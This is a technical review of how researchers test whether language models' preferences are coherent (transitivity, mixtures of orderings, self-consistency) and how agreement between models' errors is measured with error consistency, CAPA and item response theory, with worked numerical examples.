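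Part of the trend comes from position bias. If a model always picks the first option and the researcher randomises the order, its choices among the options are effectively coin flips, and about a quarter of its triples form cycles. Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis without the models that would pick one position at least about 76% of the time when the options were evenly matched. The correlation weakened only to −0.60 on the Quora questions. On the professional tasks, with 13 models left, it weakened to −0.25 and was statistically indistinguishable from zero. They consider the unfiltered results more representative, because a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. That is reasonable for someone who has to rely on the model's choices, but a weak model's inability to ignore the order of two options is little evidence about whether stronger models have developed values.

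*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) found no clear trend with scale. They took 100 of the outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each, forming a seven-step ladder. One ladder runs from a human feeling a faint flicker of contentment to a human feeling happier than ever before. The models' choices between two steps of the same ladder matched the ladder's order 97.3% of the time.

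The researchers then compared every step with each of 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times per pair, swapping the order of the options in half of the trials. A model should pick the ladder option at least as often after each step up. The project website for *Incoherent Values?* shows that GLM-4.5 Hybrid didn't do this when choosing between human happiness and saving one alligator. Its rate of choosing happiness fell at two of the steps up, even though the happiness was more intense. Since the model picks the higher step when the two steps are compared directly, any such drop breaks strong stochastic transitivity. It forms a cycle only if the rate falls from above 50% to below it.

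On average, only 59.5% of the seven-step sequences had no drop. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning did best, at 80.1%, but Llama 3.1 8B, a small and old model, scored 60.0%, ahead of GPT-5.4 with reasoning at 58.6%. The middle-sized GPT-5.4 model beat both the smaller and the larger one. Reasoning raised the scores of all three GPT-5.4 models by 17 to 33 points, but it made little difference to Opus 4.6 and lowered GLM-4.5 Hybrid's score by about 9 points.

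One reason not to read these scores as a ranking of coherence is that chance can produce drops. If a model's true rates at neighbouring steps were 50% and 55%, 20 independent trials at each would show a drop nearly a third of the time. The experiment ran at temperature zero, so its trials probably varied less than this, but Ajayi and colleagues don't report how many drops chance alone would cause.

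The other problem is that a flat sequence passes the monotonicity test. Opus 4.6 had notably flat sequences, and only 58% of its comparisons with reasoning on showed a significant upward trend. The figure was 86% for GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning, which had the second-lowest monotonicity score. A flat sequence may be sensible, for instance if the alternative is far better than every step of the ladder, but then the monotonicity test is easy to pass.

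### How a good fit can hide contradictions

The same choices can look coherent to one researcher and incoherent to another because a utility function can predict most choices but get those between closely ranked options wrong. Suppose a model chooses between every pair of ten options, 45 pairs in all. Its choices follow a ranking from 1 to 10, except that it prefers option 3 to 1, 6 to 4, and 9 to 7. A utility function based on this ranking predicts 42 of the 45 choices (93%), the most any ranking can, and only 3 of the 120 triples are cycles. Yet nine of the ten options belong to a cycle.

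In the ladder experiment, Ajayi and colleagues fitted a simple formula to 80% of the pairings, using only the step on the ladder and the identity of the alternative. They scored its predictions for the rest by AUC, the chance that the formula gives a higher probability to a random trial in which the model picked the ladder option than to a random trial in which it didn't. The average AUC was 91.8%, compared with 66.4% after they shuffled the steps. For the untuned base version of GLM-4.5, the AUC was still 79.4%, although only 10.1% of that model's sequences had no drop.

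High accuracy on held-out choices shows that a model's preferences are broadly consistent. It doesn't establish that they form a complete order, because that depends on comparisons between options the model values almost equally, and these contribute little to the accuracy figure. An evaluator should deliberately include some of these close comparisons and report the results on them alongside overall accuracy.

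### One ordering or several

Utility models treat the remaining contradictions as noise around a single ordering. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested that assumption. They had seven open-weight models compare 50 items at a time on four tasks: choosing the funnier of two jokes, the person to sacrifice to a runaway car, the city with more people, and the isotope with the longer half-life.

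For every triple of options, arranged by how often each option won overall, they measured how far the model fell short of strong stochastic transitivity, then took the average:

average shortfall = mean of max(0, max(P(A over B), P(B over C)) − P(A over C))

Some shortfall will occur by chance even if a model has a single ordering. To find out how much, they simulated choices from a single ordering without assuming any particular formula for the noise. The models' actual shortfall was significantly larger than the simulated one for nearly every combination of model and task. When they looked at one wording and one presentation order at a time, a single ordering with independent noise did not fit the choices for any combination. In one case, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the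 athlete.

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model contains several coherent orderings and switches between them from answer to answer. Voting theorists have known for centuries that coherent orderings can combine into a cycle. If a model uses the orders ABC, BCA and CAB equally often, it will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. The researchers fitted a mixture of Bradley–Terry models, with some random guessing added, and found that it often predicted held-out choices better than a single utility function.

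The failures don't by themselves show that models have conflicting values, because patchy knowledge could produce the same pattern. They also appeared on city populations and half-lives, where there is a single true order. The mixture can't explain all of the failures either. For Gemma 3 12B, it reduced to one ordering on three of the four tasks, even though the transitivity test had rejected a single ordering on those tasks.

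*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea of a mixture directly and found little support for it. Five models judged which of two moral violations was worse, based on short descriptions of breaches of seven principles such as loyalty and sanctity. Each model went through 12 sets of these, which differed in severity and in which option came first. The researchers took each choice probability from the first token of the model's answer. The majority choices fitted a single order in 60% of the 60 sets, but only 22% of the sets fitted any mixture of orders.

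The two studies' conditions are easy to confuse, but a model can satisfy some without satisfying the others. In a mixture of orderings, the shares that put A above B and B above C limit how low the share that puts A above C can be. For example, if 90% of the orderings put A above B and 90% put B above C, at least 80% do both and so put A above C.

| A over B | B over C | A over C | Majority choices fit one order | Strong stochastic transitivity | Fits a mixture of orders |
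| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.85 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 | Yes | No | No |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | No | No | Yes |

A model can therefore fail the test that Chawla and colleagues used and still have a clear majority order. The disagreement over mixtures is harder to resolve because the studies used different models and tasks. Wasson and colleagues also tested models with reasoning turned off, which may have changed the models' choices.

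Their study does show that averaging can make a mixture appear where there wasn't one. After the researchers averaged each model's choices over all 12 sets, four of the five models fitted both a single order and a mixture. One of the four was Gemini, none of whose individual sets had fitted a mixture. The averaged rankings put much the same principles at the top and bottom as most people do, but for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok they didn't match the ranking from any single set. In 26 of 30 cases, reversing the order of the options changed the ranking or its violations. Evaluators who pool answers over wordings and presentation orders should therefore test for transitivity before pooling as well as after.

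An ordering also doesn't show how strong preferences are, which matters if an AI agent has to trade quality against price. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, had six models read a description of a person's preferences and put dollar values on flights, apartments and hotels for that person. Suppose a model answers that a traveller would pay at most $300 for flight X and $380 for flight Y. If X costs $320 and Y costs $350, X is a $20 loss and Y a $30 gain, so Y could cost $50 more before the traveller stopped preferring it. Ford and colleagues also asked the models directly how much more the preferred option could cost. The two kinds of answer disagreed by large amounts, even after averaging over repeated calls, and no single set of dollar values could reproduce them. An agent that books travel might therefore choose a different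 flight depending on which kind of question its developer had used.

### From preferences to behaviour

If a model's utilities worked like goals, it would try harder when success brings about something it prefers. Zhou and Ackerman tested this with seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026). They fitted utilities to each model's choices among outcomes such as lives saved in different countries, and the utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. Then they asked the models for essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations, telling them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work was judged best. A panel of other language models compared pairs of outputs without knowing which prompt had produced each one.

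| Difference between the two prompts | Share of comparisons won by the first |
| --- | --- |
| Outcome the model prefers, or one it doesn't | 51.2% |
| Appeal to make a strong effort, or no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator, or "skilled" one | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, or no outcome | 40.5% |

The preferred outcomes made no detectable difference to quality. The other rows rule out the explanations that the models couldn't do better work or that the judges couldn't recognise it. The harmful outcomes lowered quality, so the models did not simply ignore what the sponsor would fund. They may still have treated the promise as fictional, and a larger or more believable reward might have had an effect.

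This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' results, in which models had strong preferences about which tasks to do and then did them. A utility function fitted to a model's choices can predict similar choices, but the writing experiment gives no reason to expect it to also predict how well the model will work.

### The same concepts in different tasks

Psychologists have a related test of whether someone's concepts stay the same across tasks. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, applied it to people and to models including GPT-3. They estimated how similar 30 concepts were, half of them tools and half reptiles or amphibians, in three ways:

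- from lists of features, where concepts that share many features count as similar
- from choices of which of two words is closer in meaning to a third
- from ratings of each pair on a seven-point scale

For each task, they placed the 30 concepts on a three-dimensional map and measured how much of the variation in distances on one map another map could account for. For people, the shares were 96% between features and word choices, 84% between features and ratings, and 72% between word choices and ratings. The human maps matched this closely even though the feature lists came from Dutch speakers in Belgium and the word choices and ratings came from people in the United States. GPT-3's ratings map accounted for less than half of the variation in either of its other two maps.

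Suresh and colleagues concluded that the models might lack a stable conceptual core. But GPT-3's feature lists and word choices shared 72% of their variation, which matches the lowest human figure, so its ratings were the main problem. It may have been bad at using a seven-point scale. The human ratings also combined ten people's answers, which removes noise that one person's answers would contain. GPT-3 is far behind current models, so the result is mostly of historical interest, though the method would work just as well today.

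### Writing an answer and grading it

Developers now often have a model check its own work, which only makes sense if the model applies the same standard when grading as when writing. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) gives an early example of a model failing to do this. In September 2023, ChatGPT answered 15 when asked for 7 + 8, but replied "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15.

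In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) built 12 tests of this kind and ran them on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The tests used 491 concepts from five benchmarks. In one test, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, then answers the rewritten question. In others, it gives an example of a concept or writes a deliberately flawed explanation, and later judges what it wrote.

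Some tests are easier to pass by luck than others, so they adjust each score for chance:

adjusted agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If a model agrees with itself 80% of the time on a yes-or-no test, where chance agreement is 50%, it scores 0.60. Scores varied considerably across models and tests, and accuracy on the original benchmark questions did not explain the differences.

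Mancoridis and Hitzig then compared these scores with how often the models repeated a set of medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. More self-consistent models repeated more of the mistakes, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy on medical exam questions. A 0.1 increase in the score was associated with about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake.

With only ten models, the link is suggestive at best (p = 0.036). It also depends heavily on one of the 12 tests, in which the model writes a correct answer with an incomplete reason and then endorses it. Many of the medical mistakes involved leaving out a warning or a follow-up step, so a model that tends to accept incomplete reasoning might do badly on this test and also make those mistakes, whatever its general consistency. A model that approves of nearly everything will also look consistent on tests where the expected grade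 is a yes, and Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they haven't fully separated this tendency from consistency.

The link did not hold within a single model. A model's consistency on different medical concepts did not help predict where it would make mistakes, so a developer can't use these scores to decide which of its answers to check.

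## Measuring agreement beyond accuracy

Coherence tests compare a model's answers with each other. Agreement between two models is harder to interpret, because it rises with their accuracy even when they are unrelated. If two unrelated models are each right half the time, they will both be right or both be wrong on 50% of questions. At 80% accuracy the figure is 68%, and at 95% it is about 91%.

Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 questions, each with four options, and both score 80%. Their results fall into four groups:

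| | Second model right | Second model wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First model right | 750 | 50 |
| First model wrong | 50 | 150 |

### Error consistency

The observed overlap is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, which is 0.90 here. Geirhos and colleagues compare it with the overlap expected from two unrelated models. With a₁ and a₂ for the two accuracies,

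expected overlap = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

error consistency = (observed overlap − expected overlap) / (1 − expected overlap)

In the example, the expected overlap is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so error consistency is (0.90 − 0.68) / 0.32, or about 0.69.

The numerator is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. A score of 1 means that the models succeed and fail on exactly the same questions. Models whose failures are unrelated score about 0, and a negative score means that the models share fewer failures than expected by chance. Two models with 80% accuracy can't score below −0.25, because they must both be right on at least 60% of the questions.

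Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret the score by imagining that the second model copies the first model's result, right or wrong, on some share of the questions, and is right at random with a fixed probability on the rest. When the two models are equally accurate, error consistency equals the copied share. For example, if that probability and the first model's accuracy are both 80%, a second model that copied 69% of the results would match the first on those questions and, by chance, on 68% of the others, for a total of 90%. The overlap is as large as this copying would produce, but the score doesn't show that any copying took place.

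This interpretation fails when the accuracies differ. Suppose the first model scores 95%, the second scores 80%, and the second fails on every question that the first gets wrong. The second model can't correct any of the first model's mistakes, yet error consistency is only 0.35. No higher score is possible at these accuracies, because the observed overlap can't exceed 1 − |a₁ − a₂|. If one model is perfect, the score is always 0, regardless of the other model's answers. Evaluators comparing models of unequal accuracy should report the highest possible score next to the actual one.

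### The same question or the same answer

Error consistency ignores which wrong answer each model gives. In *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2025) imagine two equally accurate systems, one that mistakes bears for cats and one that mistakes them for books. Every bear that both systems get wrong raises their error consistency, although most people would consider these very different mistakes.

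Xu and colleagues therefore look only at the questions that both systems miss:

agreement when both are wrong = identical wrong answers / questions both models miss

If the two models in the example give the same wrong answer to 50 of the 150 questions they both fail, their agreement on wrong answers is 33%. Each question has three wrong options, so models that chose among them at random would also match a third of the time. The models fail on the same questions far more often than chance predicts, but when both fail, they pick the same wrong option no more often than they would by chance. If they give the same wrong answer to 120 of the 150 questions, agreement rises to 80%.

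Xu and colleagues also correct this figure for chance, using the same kind of formula as error consistency. With chance at one third, the 33% becomes 0 and the 80% becomes 0.70. They estimate chance from how often each system uses each label, which works well for fixed categories such as cat and book but less well for the letters of a multiple-choice test. If both models spread their wrong answers evenly over A, B, C and D, the calculation puts chance at 25% because it includes the right option, which neither model can have chosen.

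One third can be too low an estimate of how often two models' wrong answers match by chance. If one wrong option attracts 60% of the wrong answers and the other two attract 20% each, two unrelated models that both answer wrongly will match 44% of the time. Xu and colleagues make a similar point about students who choose the same wrong answers in an exam. The students may share a misunderstanding, or the question may be ambiguous.

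### CAPA

CAPA, from Goel and colleagues, combines both kinds of agreement in one score. Let p₁(o) and p₂(o) be the probabilities that the models give to option o, let p̄₁ and p̄₂ be the average probabilities they give to the right option, and let k be the number of options in a question. Then

observed agreement = mean over questions of Σ p₁(o) p₂(o)

chance agreement = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × mean of 1/(k − 1)

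CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The first part of chance agreement is the probability that both models answer a question correctly. The second is the probability that both answer it incorrectly, multiplied by the probability that they then choose the same wrong option.

Hard predictions give each model's chosen option a probability of 1. Observed agreement is then the share of questions on which the models choose the same option, and p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the models' accuracies. In the example, chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.653. With 50 identical wrong answers, the models give the same answer to 800 of the 1,000 questions, so CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653) / 0.347, or about 0.42. With 120 identical wrong answers, CAPA is about 0.63.

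The table adds another pair of 80% models, which fail independently but happen to choose the same wrong option every time they both fail.

| Both wrong | Identical wrong answers | Error consistency | CAPA | Agreement when both are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 150 | 50 | 0.69 | 0.42 | 33% |
| 150 | 120 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 80% |
| 40 | 40 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 100% |

In the top row, the CAPA of 0.42 comes entirely from the two models failing on the same questions. It doesn't show that they make the same mistakes, since their choices of wrong option match no more often than chance predicts. In the bottom row, the models always choose the same wrong option when both fail, but CAPA is close to zero because they so rarely fail together. An evaluator who wants to claim that two models share particular misconceptions needs the last column, ideally with the number of shared failures beside it.

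In real data too, a model can score higher than another on one kind of agreement and lower on the other. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), a study of how well models follow paths in images, ran each model three times on the same 300 images to see whether its errors repeated. The answer to each image was a sequence of eight colours, so two runs would almost never produce the same wrong sequence by chance. GPT-5.4 was more consistent in which images it got wrong, with an error consistency between runs of 0.78, compared with 0.65 for Gemini 3 Flash. But when two runs failed on the same image, Gemini repeated the same wrong sequence more often, 56.6% of the time compared with 46.5% for GPT-5.4.

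When each question has only two options, there is one way to be wrong, so CAPA with hard predictions equals error consistency. For short written answers that have to match exactly, Goel and colleagues drop the second part of the chance formula, because two models are very unlikely to give the same wrong answer independently. For more than two models, they average the observed agreement and the chance agreement over all pairs before combining them.

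### What the answer probabilities add

When calculated from probabilities, observed agreement is how often two models would give the same answer if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. Goel and colleagues illustrate this with two models answering two questions, each with two options. The first model gives option A probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and the second gives it 0.7 and 0.6. A is right on the first question and wrong on the second. Both models choose A both times, so their error consistency is 1, the maximum. Their CAPA is only 0.21, because neither model is certain and their random draws would often differ.

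This makes CAPA sensitive to confidence as well as similarity. If one model splits its probability between two options 0.49 to 0.51 and another splits it 0.51 to 0.49, the models are nearly identical, but their observed agreement is 0.50. Two models that choose the same option with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.51 have an observed agreement of 0.51. CAPA avoids treating the first pair as complete disagreement and the second as complete agreement, but it doesn't show which pair is more alike.

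A model can have a CAPA score of zero against an exact copy of itself. Suppose it gives the right option a probability of 0.80 on every four-option question and splits the remaining 0.20 evenly. Observed agreement and chance agreement are then both 0.64 + 3 × 0.067², or about 0.653, which makes the score zero. Goel and colleagues prove that CAPA stays below 1 and consider this appropriate, because two confident models that agree should score higher than two hesitant ones. This is reasonable for measuring how often deployed models will give the same answer, but a drawback for measuring whether two models have learned the same things.

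A low CAPA score can mean that two models differ or that both are unsure. Calculating each model's CAPA with itself helps to tell these apart, because it shows how much the model's own uncertainty lowers the score. Evaluators can also report the version of CAPA that uses only each model's top answer instead of its probabilities. The difference between the two scores matters most when comparing base models with their instruction-tuned versions, because Goel and colleagues found that the instruction-tuned models gave overconfident probabilities.

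### Comparing image classifiers with people

In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues compared image-recognition networks with people. They used data from an experiment in which ten people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and then chose one of 16 categories, such as car or dog. Each picture in one set of 1,280 combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin.

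On these pictures, two people had an average error consistency of 0.33. ResNet-50, a standard network, scored 0.07 with people. CORnet-S also scored 0.07 with people, although its developers had designed it to resemble the primate visual system and had called it the best current model of part of that system. CORnet-S and ResNet-50 made much the same errors, scoring 0.71 with each other.

Part of the gap between networks and people came from their difference in accuracy. When the object's shape counted as the right answer, people averaged 78% and ResNet-50 got 18%. At those accuracies, error consistency can't exceed about 0.12, so a score of 0.07 is more than half of the maximum. The result is still good evidence that the network behaved very differently from people, but the accuracies already showed much of that. The comparison between CORnet-S and ResNet-50 doesn't have this problem, because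 both were right 18% of the time.

Vision models have since caught up in accuracy. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) tests models on images with unusual distortions, such as replacing the picture with a mosaic of other photos or covering most of it with stickers. It compares 58 models with 19 people, who gave 11,400 responses. The best models matched or beat the best people on most distortions, but error consistency between models and people ranged only from 0.15 to 0.45. (Those figures accompany the plotted results, while the main text gives 0 to 0.4.) Li and colleagues conclude that models have become more accurate without becoming more like people. However, only one person saw each image, so the data can't be used to calculate error consistency between people, which would show how high a human-like model should score.

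In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 models on 80 silhouettes that ten people had also classified, using the people's agreement with each other as a benchmark. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people, but 30 of them had lower error consistency with people than people had with each other, typically about 78% of the human level. The other four, all closed models and led by Claude Opus 4.6, reached or passed that level. Athreya and Malladi argue that accuracy doesn't explain the shortfall, but it may explain some of it. A model that is right 95% of the time can have an error consistency of at most 0.27 with a person who is right 75% of the time, so becoming more accurate can lower a model's score.

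How an evaluator prepares the images also affects the score. Earlier researchers had found that Imagen, an image-generating model, made unusually human-like errors when used as a classifier, with an error consistency of 0.31. Some suspected that learning to generate images had made it see more as people do. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, noticed that Imagen shrinks its input to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. They blurred the images for a version of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, and its score rose from 0.28 to 0.37 without any retraining, halving the remaining gap to the score between people. Wolff and colleagues point out that the human eye also loses fine detail at very short viewing times, so the blur may have made the model's test more like the one people took.

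### How precise the scores are

Agreement scores depend heavily on a few questions, especially when the models are accurate. If two models each get 95 of 100 questions right and share four of their five failures, their error consistency is 0.79. If one model had answered one of those four questions correctly, the score would have been 0.65.

Klein and colleagues recommend bootstrapping to measure this uncertainty:

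1. Draw 1,000 questions at random from the original 1,000, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all. Keep both models' results for a question together.
2. Recalculate both accuracies and the score.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

In the running example, the interval for error consistency runs from about 0.63 to 0.74. With the same proportions but only 100 questions, it would run from about 0.51 to 0.87. The same procedure works for CAPA. Agreement when both models are wrong is estimated from only the 150 questions they both got wrong, so it is less precise than an estimate from the full test. The estimate is 33%, with an interval from about 26% to 41%.

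An evaluator can also test whether a score could have come from two unrelated models. Klein and colleagues simulate many pairs of models with roughly the observed accuracies that fail independently, and count how often their scores are at least as far from zero as the observed score. With 160 questions, two unrelated models of equal accuracy will score between about −0.15 and 0.15 in 95% of tests. A score that is unlikely to arise by chance is still only weak evidence that two models are related, because some questions are harder than others for every model, and this alone pushes scores above zero.

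An evaluator can plan a new test by simulating data with the copying model described above. The evaluator chooses the accuracies and the expected score, generates results for the first model, copies the right share of them to the second and fills in the rest at random. Repeating the simulation with different numbers of questions shows how many are needed. With a true score of 0.5, Klein and colleagues found that 400 questions give an interval about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the gap between people and machines in earlier work. Halving that width takes about four times as many questions.

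They suggest at least 1,000 questions per model and an accuracy of around 75%, and advise against going above 90%. In theory, the best test is one that people get right half the time, because error consistency then equals the copied share whatever the model's accuracy. But people who fail half the time may lose motivation, which is one reason to aim for higher accuracy. Motivation isn't a concern when comparing two language models, and evaluators can select questions for difficulty as long as they report doing so.

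### Reanalysing the human comparisons

Klein and colleagues applied the bootstrap to a 2021 benchmark that compared 52 image classifiers with people on 17 kinds of altered images. Most of the experiments had only four to six human participants. People agreed with each other clearly more than with any model, so the researchers call the gap between humans and machines "probably real". The intervals for individual models were much less informative, because each overlapped with its neighbours' intervals in the ranking.

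Sampling noise therefore doesn't explain the gap, but differences in accuracy might explain part of it. People were closer in accuracy to each other than to the models, which made high scores between people easier to reach.

Overlapping intervals also don't prove that two models are tied. All the models were tested on the same images, so an unusually difficult set would tend to lower their scores together. A better test is to calculate the difference between two models' scores in every bootstrap sample and check whether the interval for that difference includes zero. The overall ranking was fairly stable. Its average Kendall correlation with the rankings from the bootstrap samples was 0.88, so on average a pair of models kept the same order in about 94% of samples. The benchmark could distinguish good models from bad ones, but often not models with similar scores.

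Klein and colleagues found a similar problem in Brain-Score, a leaderboard that ranks models by how closely they resemble the brain and human behaviour. Its operators had not stored the models' answers to individual images, so the researchers simulated them from the published scores. A version of CLIP came first, but any of the other models in the top ten could have been second.

### Choosing a measure

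The right measure depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. The last column gives the results for the two models in the running example when they share 50 or 120 identical wrong answers.

| Claim | Measure | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The models tend to fail on the same questions | Error consistency | 0.69 |
| The second model often fails where the first does | Share of the first model's failures that the second also misses | 75% (20% if unrelated) |
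| When both fail, they make the same mistake | Agreement when both are wrong | 33% or 80% (33% by chance) |
| The models' answers agree more than their accuracies imply | CAPA | 0.42 or 0.63 |
| Comparing the answers would miss some errors | Identical wrong answers as a share of all questions | 5% or 12% |

For a company that wants one model to check another, the second and last rows are the most useful, because the number of missed mistakes follows directly from them. If the company has a person review every disagreement, it will miss 50 errors per 1,000 questions in one case and 120 in the other, although error consistency is the same in both. For a researcher comparing many pairs of models with different accuracies, CAPA or error consistency is more convenient, as long as the accuracies are reasonably close.

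Sometimes the only data available are summary tables of how often a system confused each category with each other one. Xu and colleagues designed class-level error similarity for this situation. It compares how the two systems' errors are distributed over the wrong categories. It can show that both tend to mistake bears for cats, but not whether they do so on the same pictures.

Evaluators who have the individual answers should publish the four counts from the table at the start of the running example, along with the number of identical wrong answers. Readers can then calculate every measure in the table above, using hard predictions for CAPA.

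## Judging whether models share the same errors

Error consistency, CAPA and agreement when both are wrong each score one pair of models. To make a claim about models in general, such as that they are converging on the same mistakes, researchers must decide which models to include and score many pairs. They usually average the scores over all pairs, then use a regression to relate each pair's score to what the two models have in common.

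### Wrong answers on two leaderboards

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines whether models share the same errors, using published answers from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard and Stanford's HELM. Both use multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, and all of the HELM questions have four.

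| | Hugging Face | HELM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Average agreement when both are wrong | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Agreement if models picked wrong options at random | 0.127 | 0.33 |
| Change if both have the same developer | +0.07 | +0.02 |
| Change if both have the same architecture | +0.08 | Not tested |
| Change if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average | +0.05 | +0.14 |
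| Change if both are one standard deviation less accurate | 0.00 | −0.08 |

The last four rows come from the regression, which estimates each change while holding the other factors fixed. On HELM, more accurate models agreed much more often on their errors, even when they came from different developers. This link was weaker on Hugging Face, where sharing an architecture had a larger effect than a one-standard-deviation increase in accuracy.

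Some pairs of models made almost identical errors. On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 both missed about 22% of the questions and gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

The averages depend on which models are included. For Hugging Face, Kim and colleagues started with the 500 most accurate of 2,041 models and kept up to five from each person who had fine-tuned someone else's model. Popular base models therefore appear many times in slightly different versions. The regression also treats 60,726 pairs as independent observations, although each model appears in 348 of them, so its very small standard errors are probably underestimates.

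### Similarity and capability

Goel and colleagues found a similar trend with CAPA. They sorted 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy, then averaged each model's CAPA with other developers' models in its group. The average rose with accuracy on MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, and in all 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro.

The rise was steeper for instruction-tuned models than for base models. For example, CAPA between Falcon3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B was 0.04 for the base versions and 0.17 for the instruction-tuned ones. Instruction tuning makes models more confident, which can raise CAPA by itself. But the trend with accuracy also appeared when Goel and colleagues used only each model's top answer.

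The overlap between models' errors beyond chance should increase somewhat as models stop guessing. Two weak models that guess on most questions fail more or less at random, so their errors can't overlap much more than they would by chance.

The models in both studies date mostly from 2023 and 2024. Later data are consistent with their findings but cover far fewer models. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026), agreement beyond chance averaged 0.056 for pairs of models from 2024 and 0.178 for pairs from 2026. But the 2024 group had no frontier models and only one closed model, while five of the six models from 2026 were closed, so the comparison can't separate the effect of age from that of size or type. The models' agreement with human readers also rose by a similar factor.

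Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to pick the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91–93% of the time on 400 pairs, and the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56. For five small open models with an average accuracy of 66%, the average correlation was 0.20. On a safety dataset, the accuracies were much closer, at 71% for the first group and 65% for the small models, but the correlations were still 0.60 and 0.29. Higher accuracy therefore doesn't explain the whole difference in correlation.

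Correlations between forecasting errors need more careful interpretation. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Errors correlate partly because the forecasters are all predicting the same outcomes. If two forecasters put every event at 50%, both will be off by 0.5 in the same direction on every question, and their errors will correlate perfectly even if they have nothing else in common.

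### How difficulty produces agreement

Exam questions have a similar problem, because some are harder than others for every model. Suppose half the questions on a test are easy and every model gets them right. The other half are hard, and two models each get them right 60% of the time, independently of each other. Both models score 80% overall.

They agree on all the easy questions. On the hard ones, both are right 36% of the time and both are wrong 16% of the time, which makes 52%. Their observed overlap is therefore 0.76, compared with an expected overlap of 0.68 for two models with 80% accuracy, and

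error consistency = (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25

On the hard questions alone, error consistency is zero. The 0.25 comes entirely from mixing easy and hard questions.

In general, if two models have the same chance of success on each question, with average a, and succeed independently once the question is fixed, then

error consistency = variance of the success chances across questions / (a(1 − a))

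In the example, the chances are 1 and 0.6, so their variance is 0.04 and error consistency is 0.04 / 0.16 = 0.25. If every question were one that both models were certain to get right or both were certain to get wrong, error consistency would be 1. Mixing questions of very different difficulty can therefore be enough to produce a high score.

### Estimating ability and difficulty together

Evaluators rarely know in advance how hard each question is. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, estimates difficulty and ability from the same table of right and wrong answers. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, which Luo and colleagues also describe, each model has an ability and each item has an easiness:

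P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability + easiness))

A model with an ability of 1 has a 95% chance of answering an item correctly if the item's easiness is 2, 73% if it is 0, and 27% if it is −2. Some items separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than others, so a common extension multiplies ability by a number for each item, called its discrimination. Software finds the abilities and item values that best fit all the answers at once.

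The evaluator can then use the fitted probabilities as a null model by subtracting the predicted probability from the mark for each answer. A failure leaves −0.9 if the predicted probability was 0.9 and −0.2 if it was 0.2. If these remainders correlate between two models, the models agree more than their abilities and the items' difficulty predict.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) applied this method to the same two leaderboards in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, where "monoculture" means models agreeing more than they should. When the null model included ability but not difficulty, the correlations were slightly higher than with the formulas from Kim's and Goel's studies. Adding difficulty reduced them sharply and turned some slightly negative.

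The method itself causes part of this reduction. The software sets each item's difficulty so that the predicted number of models getting it right roughly matches the actual number. The remainders for that item then roughly cancel out, which pushes the average correlation across all pairs close to zero, no matter how alike the models are. The method can show that some models are more alike than the rest of the group, but it is a poor test of whether the whole group is alike.

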